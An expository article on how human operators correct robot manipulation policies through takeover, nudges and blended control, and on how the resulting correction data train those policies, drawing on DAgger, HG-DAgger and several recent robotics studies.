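# Nudges, blended control and full takeover: how operators correct robots, and what the robots learn

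## Three ways to correct a robot that is acting on its own

Many robots that handle objects now run on a policy, a learned function that turns what the robot senses (camera images, joint angles, sometimes a written instruction) into its next commands. A policy often gets through most of a task and then fails at one small step. A person watching the robot, called the operator, can step in at that moment and correct it. In interactive imitation learning, a learning algorithm improves the policy using records of these corrections, which show what to do in situations the robot's own actions led to.

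The errors that make a robot fail are often only millimetres in size. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe a connector that lands just to one side of its socket, and a gripper that closes a moment too soon and lets the object slip. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, used 150 demonstrations to train a policy to thread a thin belt over two pulleys, and it succeeded in 20% of trials. In one common failure, the fingertip went too high or too low and the belt missed the slot on the larger pulley.

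### Takeover, nudge and blend

In a simplified case of the same problem, a gripper holding a card is descending towards a slot but is 4 mm too far to the left. At every control step, the policy commands 2 mm of downward motion and no sideways motion. Here p is the policy's command, h is a complete command from the operator, and δ is an adjustment that the operator adds.

In a full takeover, the operator's command, h, replaces the policy's, so the executed action (the command the robot carries out) is h. The operator stops the descent, moves the gripper 1 mm to the right per step for four steps until it is above the slot, and then either inserts the card or hands control back. During the takeover, the operator controls everything, including what the policy was doing well, such as setting the angle of the wrist.

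In a nudge, also called a residual correction, the policy keeps running and the robot executes p + δ, the policy's action plus the operator's correction. With δ set to 1 mm to the right, the gripper moves right as it keeps descending, and it has dropped 8 mm by the time it lines up with the slot. If it had only 5 mm of room to descend, the operator would also have had to add some upward motion.

In a blend, the robot executes (1 − α)h + αp, where h is the operator's command and p is the policy's. The arbitration weight α is the policy's share, so α = 1 is full autonomy and α = 0 is full human control. Suppose α is 0.5, the policy commands 2 mm down, and the operator commands 1 mm right with no descent. The robot then moves 0.5 mm right and 1 mm down, so lining up takes eight steps instead of four, and the gripper again loses 8 mm of height. To move the robot 1 mm right with no descent, the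 operator has to command 2 mm right and 2 mm up.

Real systems use these formulas with little change. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one rule for both takeover and blending. Whenever the operator's input exceeds a small threshold, α drops from 1 to 0 for a takeover or to 0.5 for an equal blend, and it returns to 1 when the input stops. The weight can also change from step to step, as it does in *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the weights represent the human's authority instead of the policy's.

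Blends and takeovers can both be written as nudges. The blend (1 − α)h + αp equals p + (1 − α)(h − p), which is a nudge with δ = (1 − α)(h − p), and a takeover is a nudge with δ = h − p. So, at least on paper, any motion possible in one mode is possible in the others, and the same system can get two labels. The *Hand-in-the-Loop* system adds the operator's wrist motion to the policy's arm command, which makes it a nudge in the terms used here, but Smith and colleagues describe it as blending with a fixed weight. In practice, the modes differ in what the operator has to specify, which is only the change for a nudge but a whole command for a takeover or a blend. In a blend, the robot then carries out only part of that command.

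A fourth kind of feedback, directional advice, carries less information than any of these. The operator indicates which way the action should change but not by how much. In the slot example, the advice would be only "further right". *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026) represents such advice as an arrow of length one in the space of actions. To turn it into a concrete action, a designer picks a small step size e in advance and moves the robot's action by e along the arrow. In a nudge, by contrast, the operator determines the size of the change.

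The literature has no settled vocabulary for these corrections. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues use "relative correction" for advice without a magnitude. *Online Imitation Learning for Manipulation via Decaying Relative Correction through Teleoperation* (2025) uses the same term for an offset of definite size that the robot adds to its motion and that gradually fades. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) makes only a broader distinction, between absolute actions that replace the robot's own and relative corrections that guide the robot.

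### Why a robot that copies a person drifts

Most of these policies were first trained to copy human demonstrations. Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to do this, is ordinary supervised learning. A person performs the task many times, usually by remote control, while the robot records its sensor readings and the person's command at each step. A network then learns to predict the command from the readings, and training ends when its predictions on such data are close enough to the person's commands.

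The weakness is that the network learns only from situations the person got into. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard account of this problem, known as compounding error. If a cloned policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations the demonstrator met, and the task lasts T steps, the policy has about T chances to make its first mistake. After that mistake, it may face observations unlike anything in its training data and can keep erring until the task ends. The expected number of mistakes can therefore reach about T²ε. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent. The bound is tight, because on some tasks the expected number of mistakes does grow quadratically with T.

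The quadratic bound assumes that a policy can match the expert's action exactly most of the time. That is reasonable when the policy chooses among a few buttons, but not when it sets a robot arm's velocity, which varies continuously. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the expert is smooth and predictable and the physical system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out by themselves. The result covers any learner that sees only expert data and produces a similarly smooth and simple policy. In their simulation of one such system, which they designed to be hard, sending no commands eventually did better than every policy they trained.

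Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy, dataset aggregation or DAgger, that still shapes the field. It runs as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let that policy act, and record the states it visits.
3. Have the expert supply the correct action for each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data and train the next policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat, and keep the policy that does best on validation.

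After enough rounds, the training data cover the states that the learner reaches, including those it reaches by mistake. The guarantee improves from T²ε to roughly uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. When the expert can recover within a few steps, as with a gripper 4 mm off a slot, u is small and the growth is linear in T. When the mistake can't be repaired, as with a part that has rolled off the table, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. The original tests used a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwritten word recognition.

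While collecting data, DAgger can alternate between the expert and the learner, with a weight β that sets the fraction of the time the expert chooses the control. The formula resembles a blend, but it does not average the two commands into one motion.

The third step is hard to do on a robot. The original form of DAgger needs a person to label actions while the learner's own policy controls the robot, and few people can name the right seven-number arm command just by watching. In practice, as Xu and colleagues note, roboticists usually let the person take control and demonstrate the correction. The best-known method of this type is HG-DAgger, the human-gated version, in which the operator takes over at will and the takeover segments are added to the training data.

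Drift can also be controlled without corrections. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that adding random noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations can be enough, with no further rounds of expert feedback. In their simulated walking tasks, this performed about as well as DAgger or better. The proof assumes that the expert's own control steers the system back after a disturbance. A more important limit is that noise teaches a policy about situations close to the demonstrations, and many failures start elsewhere. Guo and colleagues list different lighting, a slightly moved camera, and objects added to or missing from the scene, all of which tend to show up only once the robot is working on site. These changes are a stronger reason than drift to have a person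 there to correct the robot.

### What the policy is doing while the operator corrects it

Two kinds of policy recur in the experiments. A diffusion policy, introduced in *Diffusion Policy* (2023), starts from random noise and refines it over several steps into a sequence of actions, which lets it represent several good ways of doing the same thing. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a larger network, trained on large collections of robot data, that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. VLAs handle a wide range of tasks but remain brittle. Zhou and colleagues had one put a packet of cream cheese in a basket, and its success rate fell steeply as they moved the packet further from its usual place. Guo and colleagues blame the training objective, which rewards a model for capturing the broad pattern of motion across many scenes, not for being exact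 in any one.

Both kinds usually predict a short sequence of future actions at once, called an action chunk. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) brought the idea into fine manipulation, partly to counter compounding errors. Zhang and colleagues later gave a reason it works. Within a chunk, the policy does not react to its own small deviations, so it has fewer opportunities to amplify them. This depends on the robot being stable without the policy's feedback, and the low-level controllers of many arms provide that stability.

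Chunks matter for corrections because the policy receives a new observation only when it is queried for a new chunk. In the experiments in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the robot acts 20 times a second. The policy predicts 30 actions at a time, and the robot carries out 10 of them before the next query. The command p that an operator is nudging may therefore be based on an observation half a second old. The policy cannot respond to the nudge until the next query, so in the slot example p would stay at "2 mm down" for up to ten steps whatever the operator did.

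### What the robot can record

A system may log up to five things at each step, and few systems log them all.

- The policy's command p. A nudge or a blend cannot work without it. In a takeover it exists only if the policy goes on computing commands that the robot does not carry out, as it does in the systems of Guo and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues.
- The operator's input, h or δ. Some systems obtain it by subtraction: Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, define the human's residual as the resulting action minus the policy's.
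- The executed action. It can differ from what the formula gives, because the controller limits how far and how fast the arm may move. The *Hand-in-the-Loop* system stores the observation and the executed command for every step under human intervention.
- Contact force. Xu and colleagues let the operator push on a handle attached to the arm, and they argue that positions alone are then misleading: the arm was where it was partly because someone was pushing it, and the same command will give a different result once that person has gone. They therefore added a sensor that measures contact forces and torques.
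- Markers for the start and end of a correction. These may come from a key on the handle, from a trigger that the operator holds down, or from a threshold on the size of the input. Singh and colleagues treat the onset as information in its own right, since it shows when the policy's motion was becoming unreliable.

### How the human corrects and how the learner stores it

The mode of correction is a separate choice from how the learning algorithm uses the data, but the two are easy to confuse because method names often cover both. HG-DAgger, for example, refers to both a mode (takeover) and a way of learning (adding the takeover segments to the data and retraining the policy).

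Robots commonly learn from corrections in one of three ways. Retraining builds a new policy from scratch on the old demonstrations plus the corrections. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of the base policy, the policy from before any correction data was collected. The third method freezes the base policy and trains a residual policy, a second and usually small network whose output the robot adds to the base policy's action. "Residual" can refer to either the human's nudge or this network, which can be trained without nudges. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, train a residual policy on human interventions that their system requests when it assesses the base policy as incapable. In *Res-HIL* (2026), the operator overrides the robot completely, and reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and reward, trains the residual policy.

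Sorted by both decisions, the systems named so far spread across most of the possible combinations:

| Mode | Learner changes the policy itself | Learner trains a residual policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takeover | Jiang and colleagues; Xu and colleagues | Guo and colleagues; Yuan and colleagues; *Res-HIL*; Jiang and colleagues; Xu and colleagues |
| Nudge | Li, Huang and colleagues; Xu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues; Singh and colleagues |
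| Blend | Smith and colleagues | none of these |

Zhou and colleagues do not appear because their system learns nothing, and its blended control only helps the operator finish the current task. Xu and colleagues appear in four cells because they crossed the two decisions, collecting 50 correction episodes with each method and training each type of learner on them.

The learning method alone can change the result a good deal. Jiang and colleagues trained on the same recorded takeovers with behaviour cloning of the corrections and with a preference objective, which also treats the commands that the policy proposed during the takeovers as examples of what not to do. On a task of putting a carrot in a pot and closing the lid, success over 25 trials was 28% with cloning and 52% with preferences. On picking up a banana, it was 56% with both. If a study compares takeovers with nudges and also switches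 the learning method, readers therefore can't tell which change made the difference.

With the learner held fixed, the modes can still differ in how much of the recorded motion a learning algorithm can credit to the human, and in how much time and mental effort they demand of the operator. A takeover at the slot records sideways motion and insertion, all of it the operator's, though only the 4 mm to the right was a correction. A nudge isolates those 4 mm, provided that the system logged p and δ separately. Driving every axis of an arm through a tight insertion is tiring, but so is pushing against a policy that keeps heading for the wrong place.

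## Full takeover: the operator replaces the policy

### One takeover, step by step

Most takeovers go through the same stages: a trigger, a transfer of control, the correction, the release, and a new plan from the policy. The details vary between systems, and some of them end up in the training data. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) describe their system in enough detail to follow a takeover from start to finish. They used it on two real robots, a Franka and an R1 Pro. The Franka is a single arm with seven joints. The R1 Pro has two arms, a bending torso and a wheeled base, and takes 23 numbers per command. The operator uses a leader arm, a small device with the same joint layout as the robot's arm, so that moving the device's joints moves the robot's.

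While the policy runs, motors in the leader arm move it to the joint angles the policy commands. Copper tape covers the grip, and a touch sensor reads it every 16 milliseconds. Three positive readings in a row start the takeover, so the operator doesn't need a button.

On the Franka, the operator's command replaces the policy's immediately, and the system discards the rest of the current action chunk. On the R1 Pro, touching either grip or a joystick gives the operator control of both arms, both grippers, the torso and the base. Over the next two seconds, the robot executes a blend of the policy's and the operator's commands, with the policy's weight α falling from 1 to 0. The system runs at 30 frames a second and labels frames as human intervention from the start of the takeover, so the commands in roughly the first 60 frames of each R1 Pro correction presumably come partly from the policy.

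During the correction, the leader's motors stop holding a position and only support its weight, so the operator can guide it by hand. Joysticks and buttons drive the base, torso and grippers. When the operator lets go, the human command stays in force for another 0.5 seconds on the Franka and 0.3 seconds on the R1 Pro, in case the hand only slipped. The policy then needs a new observation, because it made its old plan before the operator changed the scene. The Franka holds still until the new plan arrives. Jiang and colleagues avoid this wait by querying the policy throughout the takeover, so a recent plan is ready when the operator releases the trigger.

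Deciding when to return control to the policy also takes judgement. Before returning control, *AutoIntervene*, a system that automates the switch in both directions, checks whether the camera view looks familiar and whether the policy's proposed actions resemble ones that have worked. *AutoIntervene* (2026) warns that using only the first check may return control too early, because the scene can look normal before the policy is ready to act in it. An operator who sees only the scene may also return control too early.

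### HG-DAgger and the frames it keeps

The standard rule for turning takeovers into training data comes from *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), which taught a car to drive. They objected that the original DAgger deprives the human of normal control. Random switching between the person and the policy can feel to the driver like lag in the steering, and people respond to lag by changing how they drive. If the policy keeps control throughout, the driver has to steer without feeling the car respond. HG-DAgger therefore lets the driver decide when to take over and when to hand back control.

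They write the rule with a gate, g. The operator has some set of acceptable situations in mind. Inside that set g = 0, and outside it g = 1. The executed action is

g·h + (1 − g)·p

where h is the operator's command and p the policy's, as before. The new training data consist of the pairs (observation, h) from every step at which g = 1. These pairs join all the earlier data, as in DAgger. In the card-and-slot example, the rule discards the policy's misaligned descent, keeps the operator's sideways move and the insertion, and discards whatever the policy does after the release.

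The policies had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road, first in simulation and then in a real car with simulated obstacles. Drivers took over by turning the wheel and gave control back with a button. All methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 recorded actions and collected at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds. On the real car, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the policy trained only by cloning had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues say there was too little driving for these results to be statistically significant. The simulation is better evidence. In it, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily, while DAgger became unstable in later rounds, as the policy got a larger share of the control. This fits the team's hypothesis about lag.

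The rule is less exact for policies that predict action chunks. Ai and colleagues apply it only to the first action of each training chunk. A chunk that starts near the end of a takeover can therefore include actions that the policy chose after the operator released control, and the next policy learns those as well.

The rule also doesn't account for the operator's delay. People need time to notice an error, so the data show what to do once the robot is already in trouble, but not what to do when the trouble begins. *Improving While Deployed* (2026), a study of self-driving, warns that copying such data directly can teach a policy to react late. To address this, the study creates extra training trajectories in which the recorded correction begins half a second earlier, a second earlier, and so on.

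The rule also doesn't record why the operator stepped in. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a robot washing a cup, where the operator may take over to prevent a drop, to reposition the cup, or to finish the wash. Pulling the arm back to protect something teaches a different lesson from showing how to complete the task, but HG-DAgger stores both as the correct action for that situation. The survey recommends logging the policy's command, the executed action, what triggered each takeover, and how the episode ended. It also recommends counting any episode with a takeover as assisted, even if the policy finished it alone.

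### The jump at the moment of handover

Kelly and colleagues' policy controlled only a steering angle and a speed. With a robot arm, the operator's device and the robot can be in quite different poses when the takeover starts. Suppose the operator's controller is 5 cm to the right of the point that corresponds to the gripper's current position. If the system copies the controller's absolute position, its first command moves the gripper 5 cm to the right, which the operator did not intend.

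Switching control directly to the operator causes more trouble for robot hands with many joints. Li and colleagues, who built the *Hand-in-the-Loop* system, describe a robot hand that is gripping an object while the operator's hand is at rest. After a direct switch, the robot hand copies the resting hand and may drop the object, which they call a "gesture jump".

Even when the poses match, the force may not. Xu and colleagues studied a robot that flips books upright and presses them against a shelf. A person who takes over during the push will not instantly reproduce the robot's force, so the force on the books changes suddenly. Delays in the policy's computation and in the person's reaction add to the disturbance. Operators using joysticks and similar devices also need a short time to adjust before their corrections become accurate.

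HG-DAgger keeps these frames because a human is nominally in control. They are also some of the most valuable in the recording, since the start of a correction shows where the policy was going wrong. Xu and colleagues sample that period more often when training their own policy. If the handover is rough, doing so would also give extra weight to motion that nobody chose.

### Leader arms that follow the robot

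One remedy is to keep the operator's device always aligned with the robot. In *RoboCopilot* (Wu, Shentu and colleagues, 2025), the operator holds a pair of motorised leader arms, approximate copies of the robot's two arms, which the robot follows during a takeover. While the policy is in control, the leaders follow the robot, with their motors set stiff to keep the difference in pose small, so the operator can take over at any time without first lining up the arms. Once the operator is in control, the motors become less stiff and pass on a scaled-down version of the forces the robot meets. Ai and colleagues list another system, HACTS, whose leader also stays synchronised with the robot while the policy runs.

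Wu and colleagues tested whether policies learn more from episodes with takeovers on this system than from the same number of complete demonstrations. The hardest test was a toy kitchen, in which the robot had to open a cabinet, pick up a tomato, put it in a pot and turn a dial. The policy never completed the whole sequence after training on 45 demonstrations, but it did so 30% of the time after training on 45 episodes that included takeovers. People had operated the robot for only 52% of the recorded steps in those episodes. When the task was to carry metal beams to a distant bin, the success rate was 58.3% with 20 demonstrations and 91.7% with 20 takeover episodes. On a simpler picking task, the rates with 36 episodes were 66.7% and 77.7%, a difference of only two trials across 18 test positions.

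These results support collecting data through takeovers, but they provide little evidence about the leader arms, because both datasets came from the same hardware. Wu and colleagues also noticed that operators who saw the policy fail started the next episodes from the arrangements where it had failed, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

Aligning the poses does not automatically preserve the force. An arm under position control presses on a surface because its commanded position lies slightly beyond the surface, and the push fades if the command moves back to the arm's actual position. Wu and colleagues' leaders follow the robot's actual pose, so at takeover the operator's command would produce almost no push until the operator leaned in. Ai and colleagues' leaders follow the policy's commanded joint angles, so the operator's first command should be close to the policy's last one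 and the push should carry over. This is an inference from the two designs, and neither group reports measuring the force across a handover. *EgoWild2Dex* (2026), on training robot hands, supports the distinction. It trains policies on the commanded actions because the positions the robot reached can fail to show that the operator meant to keep pressing.

Ai and colleagues' interface, JoyLo+, is also the one with the touch-sensitive grip. Excluding the robot, the parts cost about $1,090 for the Franka and $2,515 for the pair of leaders on the R1 Pro.

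### Mapping only the change since the takeover

A cheaper remedy, which needs no motors, is to record the controller's pose when the takeover starts and from then on send the robot only the changes from that pose. The controller that was 5 cm to the right now counts as being at zero, and the robot moves only when the operator's hand does. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) do this with an ordinary virtual-reality controller. Pressing its side button connects the hand to the robot, and letting go returns the robot to the policy. Jiang and colleagues also use relative motion, as do Li and colleagues, who apply it to individual fingertips. *EgoWild2Dex* adds a check beforehand and switches control only after the differences in arm pose and hand command have fallen below fixed limits.

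Wu and colleagues consider relative mapping unintuitive, especially for someone who may have to step in at any time, and note that virtual-reality controllers transmit no forces and hide the limits of the robot's joints. Hu and colleagues reply that force-feedback hardware is specialised and expensive, and that the clutch lets people intervene at once. Both groups argue from the design of the interfaces, and neither group's main experiments compare the two kinds. Relative mapping fixes the jump in pose but helps less with force, because an operator who can't feel the contact has to judge from the cameras how hard the robot is pressing.

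### Corrections against the same number of demonstrations

Ai and colleagues ran the broadest test so far of whether takeovers are worth collecting. It covers eight tasks on three kinds of robot: the Franka, the R1 Pro, and a simulated A1 arm. Each task began with a base policy trained on 100 demonstrations, or 75 for one of the simulated tasks. The team then added either 100 more demonstrations or 100 correction episodes. They collected the corrections in four rounds of 25. After each round they retrained the policy on all the data collected up to then, so that the next round would expose the new policy's failures. The success rates below come from 25 trials per policy on the real robots and 250 in simulation.

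| Task | Robot | Base policy | 100 more demonstrations | 100 correction episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put strawberries in a bowl | A1, simulated | 53.2% | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Open fridge, pick up radio | R1 Pro, simulated | 39.6% | 30.4% | 90.0% |
| Hang a mug | Franka | 24% | 68% | 92% |
| Insert a peg | Franka | 28% | 48% | 92% |
| Prepare breakfast bowls | R1 Pro | 4% | 76% | 96% |
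| Box up books | R1 Pro | 12% | 52% | 92% |
| Put popcorn in microwave | R1 Pro | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Turn on a radio | R1 Pro | 24% | 56% | 96% |

Mean success rose from 25.6% to 58.3% with demonstrations and to 93.9% with corrections, a difference of 35.6 percentage points between the two methods. Corrections did better on all eight tasks, though the gap was modest on some. For the breakfast bowls, corrections led to 24 successes and demonstrations to 19. In the simulated fridge task, more demonstrations made the policy worse.

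The comparison matches the number of episodes but not the amount of human work. The operator drives the robot throughout a demonstration, but watches during a correction episode and drives for only part of it. Only the takeover frames enter the training set, so the correction policies learned from fewer new human actions than the policies they were compared with, which makes their lead more impressive. However, four rounds require four training runs. For the R1 Pro's large vision-language-action model, each run takes about seven hours on a machine with eight H100 processors.

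Collecting corrections at all mattered more than collecting them in rounds. In the two simulated tasks, the team also gathered 100 correction episodes in one batch, all from the base policy. That batch gave 89.2% on the strawberries and 80.0% on the fridge task, so the rounds added 3.6 and 10 points. The single-batch fridge figure is uncertain because it varied from 54% to 90% across five sets of starting positions. All five sets tested one trained network, so these numbers also don't measure how much the result would change if the team trained the same policy again.

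The simulated tasks have another limitation. A person decided when to interrupt and when to resume, but a motion planner with full knowledge of the simulated scene made the corrections. Those two tasks therefore say nothing about leader arms or rough handovers, and on the real robots the team did not compare JoyLo+ with a simpler device. The study is strong evidence for takeover data and much weaker evidence for the interface. (Ai and colleagues also compared several ways of learning from the corrections, and HG-DAgger's rule did best on both simulated tasks.)

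One finding does support giving the operator control of the entire robot at once. Ai and colleagues counted which body parts moved during each takeover on the four real R1 Pro tasks. The wheeled base accounted for an average of 34.2% of the counts, so an interface that controlled only the arms would have missed much of what operators wanted to do.

### How much the operators had to step in

Operators intervened less as the policies improved. Between the first round and the fourth, the number of takeovers per episode fell by 63.4%, the share of frames under human control by 69.5%, and the time under human control per episode by 72.0%. The remaining takeovers clustered around particular difficulties, such as getting both grippers onto the handles of a basket. The counts exclude takeovers shorter than half a second.

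A bigger omission, which Ai and colleagues acknowledge, is the time the operator spends watching. The real R1 Pro tasks last about 83 seconds on average, so a round of 25 episodes takes about 35 minutes of attention, not counting scene resets, however often the operator steps in. The 72% figure covers only active driving, so the total time a person has to be there must have fallen by much less.

To see whether the pattern depended on the operator, the team had three people with different amounts of experience correct the mug-hanging policy, each for three rounds of 25 episodes, or 225 episodes in all. The cumulative share of time under human control fell for each of them: from 16.1% to 11.8%, from 34.6% to 19.9%, and from 16.4% to 14.7%. By the end, between 40% and 55% of each person's episodes had needed no takeover. In the first round, the second operator was in control for about twice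 as large a share of the time as either of the others, so the same procedure can take one person far more work than another. With three people and no comparison group, the study can't show how much of the decline came from a better policy and how much from more practised or more tolerant operators.

### Backing up before correcting

Takeover works best when the error is large. To back the robot out of a failed attempt with nudges, an operator has to cancel the policy's command at every step and also add the retreat motion. Xu and colleagues designed their nudging handle so that people could not push the robot very far from its plan. Li and colleagues' system has a nudging mode for small corrections and reserves full takeover for serious recoveries.

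Hu and colleagues built a method around this strength. They noticed that operators who take over usually push the task forward from wherever the robot is. This teaches the policy a new skill in an unfamiliar situation, which needs a lot of data. Their first rule is that the operator must bring the robot back to a familiar state, like those in the earlier part of the demonstrations, before completing the current step. A heatmap over the camera image shows the operator where to return by marking where the grippers spent their time in the original demonstrations. The second rule is that the episode ends when the intervention does, because anything after that would start from a state that the human had partly created and that the policy might never reach by itself.

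The reason for the first rule is that going back is easier than going forward. A robot can hold a hanger above a shirt in many acceptable positions, but the hanger fits into the collar in only a few. A policy needs little data to learn the retreat, and then it can try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds half the time, the chance that four in a row fail is only about 6%.

Hu and colleagues tested this on two-armed tasks, with 60 trials for each task on the real robot. After training on five hours of data, the robot succeeded in hanging a shirt in 78.3% of trials. They compare this with 75% for an earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, which used about 89 hours. The robots, policies and exact tasks all differ between the two systems, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the comparisons within the study. On the shirt task, the method needed at most half as much data as plain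 demonstrations to reach the same performance, and it consistently did better than the team's own version of HG-DAgger.

A simulated assembly task helps explain why. Under the two rules, operators recorded between one and two frames of correction for every frame of recovery. Without the first rule, the ratio was 3 to 1 and later 10 to 1, leaving few recoveries in the data. Ending the episode after each intervention also helped on its own. Hu and colleagues also report that policies that made more recoveries succeeded more often. But those policies came from later rounds and had more training data of every kind, so the correlation does not show that the recoveries caused the success.

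Jiang and colleagues worry about the opposite problem. When an operator steps in late, the data include the retreat from the error, and a policy that copies it may retreat when nothing is wrong. In their experiments, policies trained on corrections made before the error showed about a tenth as many unnecessary recoveries as policies trained on late ones. This is compatible with Hu and colleagues' finding, since their policies also took longer on successful attempts. Recovery data seem to make policies more reliable but slower. That tradeoff is worthwhile for hanging a shirt, where one failed step ruins everything after it, but probably not for picking up a banana.

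### What the operator can no longer see

While the policy is driving, the operator can watch what it does and, with a motorised leader arm, feel it too. A takeover ends this feedback. Xu and colleagues object that the operator then cannot tell what the policy would have done next. The operator may keep driving long after the policy could have resumed, or hand back control just as it is about to repeat its mistake. On Ai and colleagues' Franka, the policy keeps making predictions during the correction, but these are only logged, and the leader arm does not move to match them.

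Jiang and colleagues give operators a headset that draws the policy's latest action chunk as a path in the space around the robot. The path keeps updating while the operator is in control, and the operator releases the trigger when it looks acceptable. Their policies did much better than ones trained with HG-DAgger, averaging 70.3% against 44.0% with a diffusion policy, but the two methods also differed in when people stepped in and in how the policy learned from the data. It is still unknown how much the display helps operators decide when to release the trigger. The path shows only where the gripper will go, and an operator whose robot is pressing a book against a shelf would also need to know how hard it is about to push.

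## Nudges added to a running policy

### A handle on a moving arm

A person who holds the arm while the policy moves it can feel how hard the arm is pressing, which a path drawn in a headset doesn't show. Xu and colleagues' correction system lets the operator push, pull or twist a handle on the end of the arm while the policy keeps running. The operator marks each correction with a key on the handle, and the system logs the policy's command, the operator's change to it and the contact forces.

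Many robot arms barely yield to a push like this, because a controller that holds a position stiffly works against any displacement. Xu and colleagues therefore used admittance control, in which the controller takes a force as input and computes a motion from it. Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, whose system also lets people guide a robot by hand, give the general rule. For motion along a single line it is

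m·a = f − d·v − k·x

Here f is the force on the arm, x is the arm's displacement from a reference position, and v and a are the velocity and acceleration of that displacement. The mass m, damping d and stiffness k are software settings. The arm moves like a weight of mass m attached to the reference position by a damped spring. In Xu and colleagues' system, the reference is the position the policy commands, so the far end of the spring moves along the policy's path.

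Under a steady push, the arm settles at a fixed distance from that path. Velocity and acceleration are then zero, so k·x = f. Xu and colleagues set k to about 1,000 newtons per metre, so holding the arm 5 mm off its path takes 5 newtons (1,000 × 0.005), roughly the weight of half a litre of water. In the slot example, moving the card 4 mm to the right takes 4 newtons. The nudge δ in p + δ is f/k, or one millimetre per newton.

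The force on the operator's hand therefore depends on the gap between where the hand is holding the arm and where the policy is sending it. The push needed shrinks as the policy's path bends towards the corrected position, and grows by a newton for every millimetre the path bends away. Once it reaches zero, the operator can let go without the arm moving. Xu and colleagues describe this as sensing the policy's "intention". The force reflects only the current command, though. The base policy in these experiments makes a new plan once a second, so the operator can't yet feel a disagreement that comes half a second later in the same plan. If the operator lets go before the next plan, the spring pulls the arm back to the old path.

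A push on the handle can also change the force the robot applies without moving the arm. If the robot is pressing a book against a rigid shelf wall and the operator leans on the handle with 10 newtons, the arm stays still and the force on the book rises by 10 newtons. The correction would not appear in a log of positions. Force readings help only if the system can separate the operator's push from the contact force. Johannsmeier and Narang estimate force from the robot's joint torques, but this estimate combines the two forces, and the policy does not receive it.

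Small corrections take little force, but the spring pushes back harder as the correction grows. Holding a 5 cm offset takes 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage, because large corrections can easily take the robot into situations unlike its training data.

### Nudge data against takeover data

Xu and colleagues tested whether nudges give better training data on the two tasks described earlier, flipping books upright against a shelf and threading a belt over two pulleys. For each task, they started from the same base policy and collected 50 episodes by nudging, 50 by takeover, and 50 new demonstrations that began from arrangements where they had seen the policy fail. All the results below are for one type of learner, a small force-sensing network that adds to the base policy's action, with 20 trials per policy.

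| Task | Base policy | Trained on takeovers | Trained on nudges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Book flipping | 40% | 55% | 100% |
| Belt assembly | 20% | 40% | 70% |

Policies trained on nudge data had success rates 60 and 50 points higher than the base policy, and 45 and 30 points higher than policies trained on takeover data. They also moved much more smoothly. The policies trained on takeovers sometimes made large, noisy movements, such as pulling the fingers out before the books could stand.

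The book result, 20 successes against 11, is hard to attribute to chance. If the two kinds of data were equally good, a gap that wide would occur about once in 800 such comparisons. The belt result, 14 against 8, would occur about once in nine. The belt numbers are also less certain, because the team seems to have tested that task more than once. Elsewhere the paper reports a 15.6% success rate for the task's base policy, which matches 5 successes in 32 trials but is impossible with 20.

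Both gaps also depend on the learning method. When the team retrained the whole base policy instead, success on the book task fell by 1.67 points, averaged over the three kinds of data, and on the belt task it rose by 18.8 points. Fine-tuning made the policies worse than the base policy on both tasks. A network that learns additions to the policy's action may suit data that arrive as small additions.

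A more serious doubt concerns how Xu and colleagues collected the takeovers. They used the same handle, but cleared the policy's queued commands and set the stiffness k to zero when the correction began. With k at zero, no spring pulls the arm back to the policy's path, so the operator can move it freely. However, the spring also pressed the tool against the book. If the robot had been pressing with 20 newtons, the operator would have to supply all 20 the moment the correction started. The method therefore causes the sudden change of force that the team lists as a fault of takeovers in general. A leader arm that follows the policy's commanded position, like the one Ai and colleagues use, should avoid much of that change, but Xu and colleagues did not compare nudges with such a device.

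Hand-guided takeover at zero stiffness can work well in a system designed for it. In Johannsmeier and Narang's system, the operator holds a button to pause the policy, and the controller restarts from the arm's measured position with zero velocity and acceleration. The controller also applies the same limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) to the operator and the policy, so the operator can't demonstrate a motion that the policy couldn't reproduce.

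They trained policies by reinforcement learning on four insertion tasks and compared hand guidance with a SpaceMouse, a small six-axis controller that the operator tilts and pushes. On memory-module insertion, the only task they repeated with five random seeds, hand guidance needed 36% fewer interventions, and final success was nearly the same (98% against 99%). One trained operator made all the corrections.

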